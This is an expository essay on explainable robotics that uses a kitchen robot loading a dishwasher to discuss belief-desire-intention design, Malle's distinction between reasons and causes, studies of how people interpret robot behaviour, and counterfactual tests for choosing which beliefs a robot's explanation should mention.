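# What explanations of a robot's action must convey to human observers

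## Robots, observers and explanations

Explainable robotics is the study of how robots can make their actions understandable to the people around them. The robots may work in homes, factories or disaster zones, and may explain themselves through speech, pictures on a screen or patterns of lights. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) reviewed 62 papers on the subject. They describe its core as autonomous agents explaining their actions and the reasons for their decisions. They say this work is needed because people who get no explanation tend to make up their own, which may be wrong.

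*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) uses a household example to open its survey of what people want explained. A person tells a kitchen robot to clear the dirty cups off the table and put them in the dishwasher. The table is nearer, so the person expects the robot to start there. Instead it drives to the dishwasher, because the dishwasher door is closed and the robot cannot open it while holding cups.

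Robots already do this chore in demonstrations. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without human help, and that lifts the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full. Someone who had watched that video might well wrongly expect the kitchen robot to manage the door with full hands too. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, startups are only beginning to test humanoids for the home, and experts think wider adoption will take years.

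### How a robot comes to act

In the classical design, a robot runs through a loop. Sensors deliver raw readings, such as camera images, distances and the angles of the robot's own joints. Software turns these readings into a model of the world, for instance a list of objects with their places and states, such as a cup on the table and a closed dishwasher door. The robot also has one or more goals. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the modelled state to the goal, and controllers turn each action into motor commands. Then the sensors take new readings, because the robot's surroundings may have changed.

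The planner works only from the model. If a reflection on the steel front made an open door look closed, the robot would still drive over to open it. Explaining the choice therefore depends on the perceived world state, which is what the robot's sensors and memory led it to represent as true when it chose, whether or not it was true.

The belief-desire-intention design, BDI for short, gives the contents of this loop names from everyday psychology. It grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of people as planning agents. Beliefs are the agent's picture of its surroundings, possibly partial and possibly inaccurate. Desires are the states of the world it aims at, and intentions are what it has committed itself to pursuing. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, set out the cycle in order:

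1. Percepts from the sensors go to a belief revision function, which updates the beliefs and checks that the new percepts do not contradict the old beliefs.
2. An option generation function derives desires from the updated beliefs and the current intentions.
3. A filter keeps the desires that look achievable given the beliefs. These become intentions, which must be consistent with one another, as desires need not be.
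4. The intentions fix the plans, which in most such systems programmers have written in advance, and the plans drive the motors.

A belief here is an item in the robot's perceived world state that its decision process uses. None of this vocabulary implies that the robot is conscious.

Wang and colleagues represent such a robot as M = ⟨S, B, G, Π⟩, where S is the set of possible states, B the robot's current beliefs, G its goals and Π a library of plans. They merge desires with goals because their robot adopts every task it gets. Each plan is a triple (τ, γ, β), where the trigger τ is the event that calls up the plan, γ is the condition under which it applies, and the body β is a list of actions and smaller plans. When an event matches τ and γ holds under the beliefs B, the robot adopts the plan as an intention.

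In the kitchen, the robot's top-level plan is storeUsedCup. It contains a smaller plan, openDishwasherIfNeeded, which applies because B contains dishwasherDoor(closed). The smaller plan's steps include navigateTo(dishwasher) and openDoor(dishwasher). The problem of full hands would appear as a precondition of openDoor. The reasons for the puzzling drive are therefore stored as explicit data, which a program can look up and put into a sentence.

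Many newer robots leave no such trail. In robotics, a policy is whatever selects the actions, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy can act without a separate world model or planner. Vision-language-action models are the prominent example. As Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, these models usually take in camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint state, and produce a short run of motor commands. The single-network versions need not contain an entry for the door. Hierarchical versions are easier to read because one model writes out a subtask in words or draws a path, and a second model carries it out. Figure also splits its system into layers, but the layer that handles goals sends a numerical code to the layer that moves the body. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, see an advantage in robots built from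 separate modules, because their internal signals, such as a planned path, also help people to understand them.

Finding a goal in a robot's network does not show that the goal steered the robot. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object. In simulation, their four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, even though simple probes could identify the newly named object from the networks' internal activity. Whether such a robot can report its reasons at all is a separate problem.

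### What people ask

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, sort the questions that an explanation answers into what, how and why. In their example a user asks for a cold carbonated drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. What is it doing? Getting a carbonated drink from the pantry. How will that produce a cold one? It will pour the drink into a cup and add ice. Why the pantry? Here they offer two answers. One is that the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning. The other is that the user can then have a cold drink when heading out later. (The answers seem to assume different facts, an empty refrigerator in one case and a last cold can worth saving in the other.)

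The two answers correspond to two senses of "why", which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "how come?" and "what for?". Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Dennett's example that planets are spherical because of physics and chemistry, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are spherical because a designer wanted them that way. For the kitchen robot, the answer to "how come?" is that the door is closed, and the answer to "what for?" is that the robot is going to open it so that the cups can go in.

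Researchers do not quite agree on which sense to put first. Sakai and Nagai hold that "what for?" is particularly important. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, match "what" to the robot's goal, "how" to its plan and "why" to its current knowledge of the context, which is closer to "how come?". In the kitchen the choice may hardly matter, since anyone who knows dishwashers can infer from "the door is closed" that the robot is going to open it. Observers could fail to make that kind of inference with a less familiar machine or task.

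People also tend to ask about behaviour as a whole. Love and colleagues contrast the question "Why did the robot not go to the kitchen" with "Why did pose estimation fail?", which only someone who knew the robot's components would think to ask. The robot therefore has to find the relevant component itself.

Their first example also names something that did not happen. This is typical, according to Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. People ask contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other unsaid. In the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, which Miller adopts, the fact is what happened and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. For example, if someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "because she was hot" is good if the foil is leaving the door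 closed, but poor if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well.

The person in the kitchen who asks "Why did you go to the dishwasher?" most likely means "rather than to the table". For that foil, the closed door is only part of the answer. The robot has to open the door whichever way it goes first, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door with cups in its hands. If the person meant "rather than to the sink", expecting the robot to wash the cups by hand, the answer would be the instruction the robot was given. If somebody standing next to the dishwasher meant "rather than asking me to open it", neither the closed door nor the robot's inability to open it while holding cups would explain much.

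A contrastive question is in one way easier to answer than a plain one, because the robot can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share. But the robot has to guess the foil, and it may also have to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. According to Marfil and colleagues, a robot can answer "why am I going to do it?" from its plan and its present knowledge, but it has to imagine an alternative to answer "why did I do this instead of that?" The kitchen robot's alternative is simple to work out, because the robot would have arrived at a closed door with its hands full.

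Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has an implicit foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people ask about plain facts mainly out of curiosity and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. So their objection has less force when someone asks about a robot that has just surprised them.

### Reasons and causes

A reason is a belief or goal that an agent acted on, while a cause is any factor that produced the behaviour. For example, people ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but for the causes of a fall. Miller describes a theory of everyday explanation that the psychologist Bertram Malle built on this difference. In this theory, people give only causes for behaviour they consider unintentional. For intentional behaviour, they can give the agent's reasons, the background that led to those reasons, or the factors that allowed the action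 to succeed.

All of these have counterparts in the kitchen. The robot's belief that the door is closed and its goal of loading the cups are reasons. Somebody shutting the door after breakfast is background to the belief. The gripper's fit with the handle is an enabling factor. If a wheel slips and the robot bumps the table, the bump has a cause but no reason.

For a robot, "in the light of which" has to mean only that its decision process used the item when it chose. People seem ready to talk about robots' reasons in this sense. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the explanations they expected from robots cite what the robot knows, wants and perceives. The distinction also matters in practice, because a person can dispute a reason ("the door is open, look again") or make it irrelevant by opening the door, whereas a mechanical cause such as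 a slipping wheel needs a mechanic.

### What the observer has to decide

Much of the research on explainable AI deals with systems that label things. Miller's running example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, the program's explanation is that the animal has eight legs, whereas a beetle has six. The user knows what the program is for, the picture doesn't change, and the program doesn't move among people. Anjomshoae and colleagues call this kind of explanation data-driven, because it traces how an input led to an output, and distinguish it from goal-driven explanation, which concerns agents that pursue goals.

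An observer may need to ask a robot what it is doing. Sakai and Nagai observe that the user of a classifier already shares its task, while a person and a robot may not share a body type, background knowledge or context. A robot may also have several goals. Miller suggests that questions about goals may be more common with a planner for a search-and-rescue robot, which may have to search, take pictures, deliver first-aid packages and return to refuel, than with his arthropod program.

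Action also takes time, and the right explanation can change while the robot is moving. If an observer asks what it is doing when it is halfway across the floor, the answer may be that it is going to open the door. A minute later, the answer may be that it is fetching the cups. Because other people are using the room, the observer may also have to respond to the action, perhaps quickly. The contrast with classifiers is only partial, since a doctor who reads a label on a scan has to act on it too. The kitchen robot may well have used an image classifier to form its belief about the door, in which case "how do you know it's closed?" is a data-driven question within a goal-driven one.

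Here, an observer is anyone who sees or is affected by a robot's action. Observers have different decisions to make. A bystander, such as a guest crossing the kitchen, decides where to walk and whether to keep clear, and may know nothing about the order concerning the cups. The user, who gave the order, decides whether to let the robot carry on or correct it. A teammate, who is doing part of the job, decides what to do next, such as whether to bring the plates over now. A supervisor, who is responsible for the robot over a longer period, decides whether it may keep doing the chore unattended or needs repair. One person can move through several of these roles in a minute.

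Only scattered passages in the literature support this division. Wang and colleagues mention a case where user A has told the robot to clean the kitchen and user B does not know why it is heading there. Anjomshoae and colleagues list researchers' motives for building explanations into robots and other agents, including collaboration, control (deciding how much autonomy to grant) and debugging. Of the 62 papers they cover, only eight cite control and three cite debugging, so the supervisor's decisions get rather little attention, at least under those headings.

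### Three candidate parts

According to one proposal, an explanation could help with such decisions by conveying three things. The first is the perceived world state, or as much of it as bears on the choice. For example, the robot has detected that the dishwasher door is closed. The second is the purpose, the state of affairs the action is meant to bring about, such as an open dishwasher and, beyond that, clean cups. The third is the shared plan, which divides the steps towards a common goal between robot and people, with what one does depending on what the other does. In this case, the robot opens the door and brings the cups, and the person brings the plates once the door is open.

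The perceived world state is mostly an answer to "how come?", and the purpose is mostly an answer to "what for?". The shared plan shows what the observer should do now, a question that the division into what, how and why leaves out.

Several findings could count against the proposal. People might do just as well with one part of the explanation as with all of it, or they might infer the other parts from that one, as they probably can with a dishwasher. They might need information that none of the parts contains, such as how sure the robot is or what it will do if the door sticks. A robot might also give a complete and fluent explanation when nothing in it had produced the action.

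In the kitchen example, the shared plan is the part of the explanation most open to doubt. It may be empty for a person who has only given an order, because none of their steps depends on the robot's. But someone already walking over with a stack of plates can use it to decide whether to wait a moment or open the door themselves and save the robot the trip.

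## Why people expect a robot to give reasons

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and goals, and an explanation of the kitchen robot's action can do much the same. Researchers have argued that robots should explain themselves this way because people already think about robots in these terms. Their argument starts from Malle's theory of everyday explanation.

### Four modes of explanation

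Malle's distinction between reasons and mere causes depends on which actions people consider intentional. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, list the five conditions for intentional action that Malle and Knobe drew from people's ratings and definitions. The agent must want an outcome, believe that the action leads to it, intend to perform the action, have the skill to perform it, and be aware of what it is doing. A robot with goals, beliefs and plans can meet the first four in a functional sense. Awareness is harder to meet, though a robot that checks its progress against its plan has something with a similar function.

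Suppose a household robot breaks a glass. If the glass slipped because the gripper was wet, the breakage was an accident, and people will want only the cause. If the robot instead threw the glass into the recycling, the explanation consists of reasons, such as that the robot believed the glass was an empty jar and wanted the jars cleared away.

Malle calls the background to these reasons their causal history. For example, the robot might have seen very few tumblers in training, or somebody might have programmed it to sort the recycling on Thursdays. The robot did not consider either fact when it acted. An enabling factor might be that the bin has a pedal the robot can press.

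The same fact can be a reason for one behaviour and only a cause of another. A robot that registers a low battery and drives to its charger has a reason for going there, but if the battery runs out and the robot stops in the hallway, the stop has only a cause. Thellman and de Graaf therefore point out in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, a 2023 workshop paper, that a robot must be able to tell its actions from its accidents to follow Malle's scheme. A belief-desire-intention robot can check whether the behaviour was a step in one of its plans, but a robot whose network turns images directly into motor commands may have no list of plans to check.

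People also choose whether to word a reason as "it thought the jar was empty" or "the jar was empty". Both give the robot's belief as its reason, but the first leaves open whether the jar was empty.

### The argument for beliefs and desires

Maartje de Graaf, who studies human-robot interaction, and Malle made the case for reasons in 2017. Its steps are roughly these:

1. People explain intentional actions by the agent's beliefs and desires.
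2. They treat robots the same way.
3. People understand an explanation when it uses the framework that they already use themselves.
4. Robots should therefore explain their intentional actions by beliefs and desires, in everyday language.

In Miller's version of the argument, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

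The opening step needs a small qualification, because under Malle's own scheme people can also explain an intentional action by its history or by what made it possible.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke also support the argument with a practical point from Dennett. He described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves, which are to work from its physics, to work from its design, or to assume that it will make the best move given the rules and its aim of winning. The physics involves far too many variables, and the best programs are too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. That leaves treating the computer as a rational player with beliefs and goals, which Dennett called the intentional stance. A guest in the kitchen is in a similar position with the robot. An engineer with the robot's logs may be able to work from the design, at least for some faults, so the point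 applies more to bystanders and users than to the people who repair the robot.

### Do people explain robots as they explain people?

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke directly compared how people judge the same behaviour in a person and in a robot. They showed 90 university students in Sweden captioned pictures of eight kitchen scenes with a character called Ellis. For 47 of the students Ellis was a person, and for the other 43 a humanoid robot. Ellis, for example, mopped the floor, made a fantastic cake, burned the cake, broke a glass and lied about having cooked the dinner. The students rated on seven-point scales how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a personality trait.

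The students gave intention an average rating of 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Their ratings of causes did not differ significantly between the two in 46 of 58 comparisons. (The published count is 58, although seven causes for eight behaviours would make 56.) But they thought the robot had somewhat less control over its behaviour than the person, 4.08 against 4.61, with the largest gaps for lying and for being happy.

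The average intention ratings for the person and the robot are nearly identical because two differences cancel out. The students rated good behaviour as more intentional in the person, at 5.40 against 5.00, and most of the bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot. They also found a conscious goal in burning the cake slightly more plausible for the robot than for the person, at 2.3 against 1.4, though both ratings are close to the bottom of the scale.

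The design also limits how well the ratings test the argument. None of the seven causes named a belief, so the experiment bears on desires much more than on beliefs. And captions such as "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" described the robot in mental terms before the students rated anything.

Thellman and de Graaf cite this experiment and de Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. According to *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), de Graaf and Malle also had people rate how intentional, desirable and surprising various behaviours were, with each person judging either humans or robots. The ratings for humans and robots were much the same for one set of behaviours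 but differed for another.

Free-text answers avoid the problem of ready-made options. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (December 2025), Hana Kopecka and Jose Such showed each of 180 people in the UK one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, essentially a base with an arm, scores about 10 out of 100 on a scale of human likeness. The small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. Each person read ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot.

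Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. Of the resulting 1,800 explanations, 64 per cent were anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. More humanlike robots drew more of these explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.176), and people expected mostly mental explanations even from the Toyota robot, an arm on wheels. However, they were clearly more likely to describe the Toyota robot in mechanical terms, for instance by saying that the dark had triggered its sensors.

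How well these percentages support the argument depends on how the explanations were coded. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the fridge, although the sentence contains no mental word and could equally explain why a smart fridge ordered milk. "Because the user asked for recommendations" did not count, although in Malle's terms the robot could well have believed that the user asked and acted on that belief. The study also had no human comparison. Kopecka and Such suggest that describing the robots as autonomous household helpers that explain themselves may have raised the percentages for all three.

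In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched animated traffic scenes, drawn from a set of 14, and explained what a blue car did. Half read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated the explanations for quality and for how far they dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. The label made no detectable difference to either rating. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured "no difference" by about fifty to one.

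That is stronger evidence than a non-significant result, but it concerns only how people write explanations. The raters' questionnaire described the car as self-driving whichever version the writer had seen, so the ratings cannot show whether listeners want the same thing from a machine as from a driver. The writers had also read the car's goal before they began, which makes it less surprising that they mentioned goals. Still, when Gyevnar and colleagues asked only for a description of what the car did, 38 per cent of the answers contained phrases that express purpose, such as "in order to" or "to let". The count is rough because it includes phrases like "have to", which do not always express a goal.

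Some findings fit less neatly into a division between talk of minds and talk of mechanisms. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* reports on explanations that 348 people gave for the behaviour of humans and robots in videos. The theme that best covered both was "ground rules", principles against which an agent checks its options, which lies somewhere between the two kinds of talk. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* raises the possibility that people equate a robot's programming with its personality. This might help to explain why, in all eight scenes, the students in Sweden rated a personality trait lower on average as a cause of the robot's behaviour than of the person's. They may, for example, think of a robot as badly programmed where they would call a person careless.

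In Malle's scheme, programming belongs to the causal history of reasons. So people seem to use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, but not always in the same proportions. There is good evidence that people look for a robot's goals. The evidence that they look for its beliefs is weaker, because much of it depends on counting plain statements about the world as things the robot believed.

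### Is it only a convenient fiction?

People who talk about a robot's beliefs may not think that it has any. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel found that people read actions and intentions into the movements of simple geometric shapes. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke give the example of a cartoon in which Donald Duck angrily chases Chip and Dale, who are trying to steal his pancakes. Viewers understand the scene without believing that Donald exists. If people talk about robots in the same way, a robot that talks about its own beliefs might be telling a story about itself, and designers would need some other reason to let it do so.

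Dennett's reply, as Datteri (2025) describes it in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, is that people calculate a prediction the same way whether or not they think the mental states are real. Suppose two people attribute to the kitchen robot the belief that the dishwasher door is closed and the goal of loading the cups. Both will predict that it is about to open the door, even if only one of them thinks a robot can literally believe something. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) similarly aims for people to have a coherent mental model of an AI system, and treats whether that model is philosophically correct as a separate matter.

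The reply holds as long as both observers attribute the same states to the robot. But someone who takes the robot's mind literally may well attribute more states, such as annoyance at being interrupted or an understanding that a guest is joking, and would then make different predictions. People seem to attribute few of these extra states, at least in the explanations they give. Of the 1,800 explanations that Kopecka and Such collected, only four cited a feeling and two cited a choice between alternatives.

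For robots built on beliefs and goals, the objection that their reasons are fictional is also weaker than it sounds. If a belief is just an item that the decision process uses, then "the robot believed that the door was closed" is true or false whatever one thinks about machine minds. One still has to check, for each robot, whether its stated reasons match its computation.

### Crediting a robot with too much

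The claim that people understand an explanation best in their own terms has less direct support than one might expect. Thellman and de Graaf reason that because people readily explain robots' actions by beliefs and desires, they will be comfortable when robots explain themselves the same way. But people can be comfortable with an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kopecka and Such also caution that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would prefer or find most useful.

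*Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that shows how people can form a wrong idea about a robot. In the online experiment, 155 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. A person twice distracted Pepper deliberately and moved the ball while the robot was looking away. Nineteen per cent of the viewers predicted that Pepper would still be able to find the ball.

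Thellman, Koenders and colleagues interpret this prediction as a sign that the viewers credited Pepper with a second-order belief, which is a belief about somebody's state of mind. Here, it is the belief that the person is trying to deceive the robot. A first-order belief is about the physical world, for example that the ball is under the red cup. Thellman and de Graaf write that robots arguably act mainly on first-order beliefs and have no working theory of mind, so these viewers were expecting an ability that Pepper lacked.

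In a later game about dividing resources, viewers who had made this mistake were less willing to accept what they considered unfair offers from the robot. But when asked directly how well the robot reasoned about other minds, they answered no differently from the other viewers, so a designer who relied on a questionnaire would have missed the problem.

Four viewers in five did not make the mistake, and the 19 per cent who did may not all have credited Pepper with insight into the person's motives. People often don't know what a robot can perceive, and a viewer who thought that Pepper had a camera in the back of its head would have made the same prediction.

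The experiment also does not show that talk of beliefs causes the error, because Thellman, Koenders and colleagues varied whether viewers saw the robot succeed and did not compare ways of describing the robot. It is a plausible inference that explanations mentioning beliefs could lead to the same error. If a robot says "I know you moved the ball", a listener who is used to talking with people could easily conclude that the robot also knows why.

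A robot can use the same vocabulary to correct a mistake. If it says "I thought the ball was still under the blue cup, because I was looking away", the listener learns that it didn't see the ball being moved, but not whether it suspects a trick. For that, the robot would have to add something like "I can't tell when people are trying to fool me".

Thellman and de Graaf agree that robots need to help people with second-order beliefs, but they doubt that reinforcement learning, which they consider the dominant technique in explainable robotics, is suited to this. They base their doubt on a computer model of the mistakes that five-year-olds make about other people's false beliefs. In that model, a reinforcement learner can only lower its rating of a failed strategy, whereas a learner that stores examples can use an explanation of the failure to progress to reasoning about what others believe.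 The model is only distantly related to a robot's explanations, and a robot can state its limits in a fixed sentence without learning anything.

### What survives of the argument

A more modest version of the argument still seems right. People tend to look for a purpose in what a robot does, and they readily accept facts about the situation as its reasons. An explanation that gives the robot's reasons fits the guess they are already making and can correct it. The argument doesn't establish which belief or goal the robot should mention, or whether goals or beliefs help people more. Thellman and de Graaf note that the listener has to know which desire the action could satisfy, not just that the agent has one. The argument also covers only intentional actions, so a robot that accidentally dropped a glass should just say that its gripper was wet.

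The robot can also give a reason without talking about its mind. "The door is closed" explains the trip to the dishwasher as well as "I believe the door is closed", and it suggests less about what else the robot might believe. The longer form is useful when the robot could be wrong. For robots whose looks lead people to overestimate them, Kopecka and Such suggest trying less anthropomorphic explanations, such as "my camera shows the door as closed", but they have not tested whether this works.

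This wording would not be enough if a guest hid one of the cups as a joke. The robot could truthfully say "there is no cup on the table", but the guest might still wonder whether it was playing along. The robot would do better to add that it can't tell whether anyone moved the cup on purpose.

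## What the robot perceived and how it shaped the choice

When the kitchen robot says "the dishwasher door is closed", it could be doing one of three things. It could be describing the actual state of the door. It could be describing its perceived world state, which includes the door along with many other details, such as the colour of the cups and the charge left in the battery. Or it could be identifying the detail in that perceived state that made a difference to what it did.

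The facts, what the robot perceived and what influenced its choice often differ. The door may be open while the robot has it recorded as closed. Someone the robot hasn't detected may be standing next to the dishwasher, ready to open it. The robot may have registered that the cups are blue, although their colour did not influence its route. Marfil and colleagues add perceptions that a robot disregarded, which they think may cause unforeseen results. If a robot detects a wet patch on the floor, ignores it and skids, the most useful explanation mentions the patch.

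### What people think a robot can sense

Observers cannot readily tell what a robot senses. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) name this difficulty and argue that robots' explainability depends on solving it. Someone who misjudges what a robot knows about the room will have trouble talking to it about objects or predicting how it will react when something changes.

Field of view is a simple example, because people see more than 180 degrees around them but the Pepper robot's camera covers only 54.4. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, had 41 people assemble a model aeroplane from parts on a table in front of Pepper. For each part, people asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. They judged correctly 66 per cent of the time,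 when guessing would give about 50. They were right 95 per cent of the time when a headset showed them virtual blocks on the table at the edges of Pepper's view. But their confidence was almost the same, at 5.7 out of 7 without any aid and 5.9 with the blocks, so anyone who was guessing may not have noticed, and would then have had little reason to ask the robot what it could see.

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, studied the same problem with eye tracking. They showed people videos in which someone drew a curtain in front of Pepper and moved a ball from one basket to another. Pepper then had to point to the ball, and the eye tracker recorded which arm the viewers looked at before it moved. With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 recorded looks went to the arm on the side where the ball had been, as if the viewers thought that Pepper couldn't see through the cloth. With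 a transparent shower curtain, the looks split four to six, so the viewers showed no clear expectation either way. (In a third version, the baskets made a noise. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that viewers expected Pepper to hear the move, but by their own description the looks they report would mean the opposite.)

When Thellman and Ziemke let some viewers see Pepper succeed behind the blackout curtain or fail behind the transparent one, correct predictions rose from 26 per cent in the first trial to 64 per cent in the second, then stayed around 70. A written notice about what Pepper could sense helped less. Viewers who read one predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, although the notice did help in the blackout trial. Only about 38 per cent of trials produced a usable look, so the experiment could easily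 have missed a moderate benefit.

The notices described Pepper's abilities in general. An explanation can also report what the robot perceived on this occasion, for example "I can't see the left end of the table from here". Neither experiment tested such a sentence. Thellman and de Graaf point out that a robot must refer to objects in terms that let people identify them. The robot may label a cup with a number or a set of coordinates, but a person needs a description such as "the white cup by the kettle". If the robot detected the door through a wireless signal from the dishwasher, it should mention the signal, since an observer who sees the robot facing the other way could not guess it.

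### Would the robot have acted otherwise?

If a robot listed everything it perceived, observers would struggle to find the reason for its action. One test is to include a belief only if the robot would have acted differently without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. As Halpern (2015) puts it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A.

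Suppose d(B) = a, where d is the robot's decision process, B is its set of beliefs and a is the action it returns. To test a belief, one changes it, leaves the rest of B alone and runs d again. The belief passes if the result is no longer a. "Without it" is slightly ambiguous. If one deletes the entry for the door, the robot doesn't know whether the door is open and might drive over to look. If one changes the entry to "open", the robot goes to the table. A contrastive question removes the ambiguity, because the change then has to produce the foil, which here is going to the table first.

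In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) automate this kind of test. A behaviour tree is a control program that arranges a robot's checks and actions in a branching structure and runs through them in a fixed order. Their software uses the tree and some knowledge about the task to build a model of what influences what. When asked "why A and not B?", it searches for changes to the recorded situation that would have led to B. In their example, a robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The robot replies that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower it would have repeated the sequence. The method needs a record of past states and assumes that the same inputs always produce the same decision, which is not true of every robot.

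In the dishwasher scene, the person expected the robot to go to the table first. The test gives these results:

| Belief | Changed to | What the robot would do | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is closed | The door is open | Go to the table first | Yes |
| I can't open the door while holding cups | I can | Go to the table first | Yes |
| There are used cups on the table | There are none | Stay where it is | Not for this question |
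| The cups are blue | The cups are red | Go to the dishwasher first | No |

The cups on the table are a cause of the trip, so the robot should mention them if someone asks why it is moving at all. But they don't explain why it went to the dishwasher first, because removing them would not have made it go to the table instead.

### When the belief is false

In the earlier example, a reflection makes an open door look closed. The robot's trip can be explained by its belief that the door is closed, though not by an actual closed door, because the robot would have gone to the table if it had represented the door as open.

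"The door is closed" presents this belief as a fact. A person in the next room will probably accept it, with no hint that it might be wrong. A person looking at the open door can tell that the sentence is wrong, but not why. The robot may have misread the door, relied on something it saw an hour ago, or meant a different door, such as the oven's. "I detected a closed door" shows both people that the trip depends on a sensor reading, so they can check it and tell the robot that it saw a reflection. If the reading is old, "the door was closed when I last looked" would be better still.

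### When either belief would have been enough

Suppose the door really is closed and the dishwasher is also full of clean plates, which the robot needs free hands to take out before it can load anything. Either reason would have been enough on its own for the robot to go to the dishwasher first, so neither belief passes the but-for test, and an explanation based only on that test would mention neither.

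Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. Halpern's definition handles such cases by testing sets of facts. A set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts hold and the outcome happened.
2. If the facts had been different, the outcome would not have happened, provided that one may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were.
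3. No smaller set of facts meets both of these conditions.

If the door had been open and the rack empty, the robot would have gone to the table. Its beliefs that the door was closed and the rack was full are therefore together a cause of the trip, and the robot should mention both.

Holding other facts fixed helps identify the cause when one event produces an outcome before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Holding that fact fixed and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw is the cause.

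The kitchen robot's program might similarly check the door first and, if it is closed, send the robot off without checking the rack. The closed door alone then caused the trip, and "I came because the door is closed" is accurate. But if someone hears this and opens the door for next time, the robot will check the rack, find it full and go to the dishwasher first anyway. Someone who wants to change what the robot does needs to hear about the plates too, even though they played no part in this trip. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Which definition is useful for explaining a robot's action may depend on whether the listener wants to know what happened or to change what the robot does.

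### Which contents people rated as useful

The but-for test selects roughly what Wang and colleagues call key contextual factors, the robot's beliefs about the situation that made it choose the action. To test whether people want to hear these, they surveyed 33 volunteers online, all students, doctoral researchers or faculty members at several academic institutions. Each volunteer saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read at least three of six short scenarios in which the robot did something likely to be unexpected. For each scenario, they rated six explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

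| What the explanation contained | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 | 0.87 |
| Key contextual factors plus a redundant action | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 | 1.09 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 | 1.20 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| The action alone | 1.53 | 0.88 |

The volunteers clearly wanted more than a description of the action, which they rated lowest. They rated the high-level goal almost as low, perhaps because the robot's user had set it. They preferred key factors to a long list of beliefs by a smaller margin, half a point. Wang and colleagues think the longer explanations scored lower because they didn't isolate the factors that mattered. That is plausible, but they report no statistical tests comparing the types of content, so the order of the top three is less certain than the large gap between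 them and the bottom two.

The top rating may also be due partly to the stated intention, not the beliefs alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer concise explanations that state both the relevant factors and the intention behind the action.

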